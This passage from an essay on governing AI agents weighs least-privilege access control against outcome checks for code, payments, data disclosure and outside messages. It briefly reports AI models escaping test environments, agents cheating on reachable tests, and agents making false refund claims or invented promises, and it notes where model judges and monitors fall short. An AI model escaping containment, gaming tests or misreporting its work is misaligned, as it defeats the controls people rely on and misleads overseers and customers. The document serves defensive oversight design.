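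Now suppose 40 of the 50 harmful tasks used access that no legitimate task needed. Removing that access leaves ten harmful tasks. If the check still catches 90%, it misses one, and the cost of irreversible harm falls from $250,000 to $50,000. The check would have to catch 98% of harmful tasks to achieve the same reduction without any change to permissions.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges every alarm correctly. If she gets used to false alarms and clears 15 of the 45 real ones, 20 harmful tasks go through instead of five.

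### The case for ordinary access control

Many security practitioners think companies should configure the controls they already have before adding new ones. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* collects their advice, which includes least privilege, sandboxes, logs, a named person responsible for each agent and a gradual rollout. Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI’s Next Breach Will Start in the API Path* describes companies granting an agent broad permissions so that a pilot runs smoothly, then leaving them in place. On this view, agents expose and speed up old access-control failures, and checks on a model's behaviour cannot make up for excessive permissions.

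Recent incidents strongly support this view. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, written by the marketing chief of the security company Mimecast, discusses three cases in which AI models got out of test environments. In one, the models found a new way out, and in the other two, they used routes that people had left open by mistake. A narrower token would also have protected PocketOS's database, and tighter network rules could have stopped most of the AISI agents' behaviour, both without anyone having to define a good outcome.

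Access control can also be much more specific than a list of permitted operations. Schneider argues that policies written for a particular application allow a richer notion of "minimum access". A task token that lists forty invoices by number is such a policy, so properly configured access control would have stopped the subscription renewal.

Configuring permissions properly is difficult. To list the forty invoices, the company has to describe the task in much the same detail as an outcome check requires. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because people have to configure each new capability. When configuration takes too much work, people tend to grant broad access instead.

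Even well-configured access controls leave an agent choices about how to use its permissions. TechRadar's article acknowledges that these controls reveal nothing about what the agent does with them. An agent allowed to edit one file can introduce a bug, and an agent allowed to email one customer can promise her a refund she isn't due. Access controls can prevent either only by removing permissions the agent needs for its work.

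Ordinary access control is therefore enough for an agent whose permitted actions are all harmless in any order and with any content, such as one that only searches public documents. Other agents need additional controls, but access control should still come first because it can block an action before it causes harm and doesn't depend on a judge.

### Outcome checks as a supplement

A more modest claim is that companies should use outcome checks alongside permissions. The extra checks aren't free, since they add delay and rules that somebody has to maintain, as NHIMG notes. How much they add depends on the task:

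| Task | What a check can establish | What it can miss | Permission that remains necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Which files changed, and whether tests pass | Bugs outside the tests, and cheating | No access to hidden tests or live systems |
| Payments | Whether payments match approved invoices | A mistake in the approved list | Limits on amounts and recipients |
| Data disclosure | Whether a known file reached a known recipient | Paraphrased or indirect leaks | No access to data the task doesn't need |
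| Messages to outsiders | Recipient, attachments and claims that match records | Tone, and promises in ordinary language | Limits on recipients and on sending without review |

**Code changes** come closest to supporting the strong claim that outcome checks can replace permissions. An agent can work on an isolated copy with very few restrictions, and the company can inspect the changes before accepting them and easily discard a bad copy. But isolation itself limits access, and METR's results suggest that it is risky to rely on tests the agent can reach.

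A model cannot completely replace tests either. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with people on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on whether an agent had read files it should not have, damaged its environment or used too many resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking all its actions through a long log. A company should therefore use exact checks for forbidden files and still have a person review changes that will go into a live system.

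**Payments** are the best case for adding an outcome check. The company can state the required result exactly, and the bank keeps a record that the agent cannot edit. This easily meets Ouchi's condition for controlling by results, that somebody can measure the output. Matching each payment to an invoice would catch errors that a spending limit allows, such as paying $400 to the wrong approved vendor. The limit still caps the loss when the check fails or runs late.

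**Data disclosure** is the weakest case for replacing permissions with outcome checks. Nobody can undo a disclosure, and Schneider's result means that data may have leaked even if the final state is clean. The company should put most of its effort into keeping unnecessary data away from the agent and restricting where the agent can send anything. A check before sending can still stop an obvious mistake, such as attaching 4,000 customer records to a message for one customer. Once data has been sent, the company can use a check mainly to work out whom it has to notify.

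**Messages to outsiders** combine statements that software can verify with statements it can't. If an agent writes "we have refunded $686", software can look for the refund in the ledger before sending the message. This would catch many of the false claims in Advani's study without asking a model whether the message sounds right. A promise such as "we will make sure this never happens again" has no matching record, and Mohammadi's judge missed most of the invented promises it was shown.

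A company can reduce this risk by having the agent use approved wording for refunds, prices and contract terms, and by having a person review any other message that might commit the company to something. There have to be few enough of these messages for that person to read them. An agent that answers routine delivery questions could send most replies itself, while one that negotiates with suppliers would probably need a person to approve every offer.
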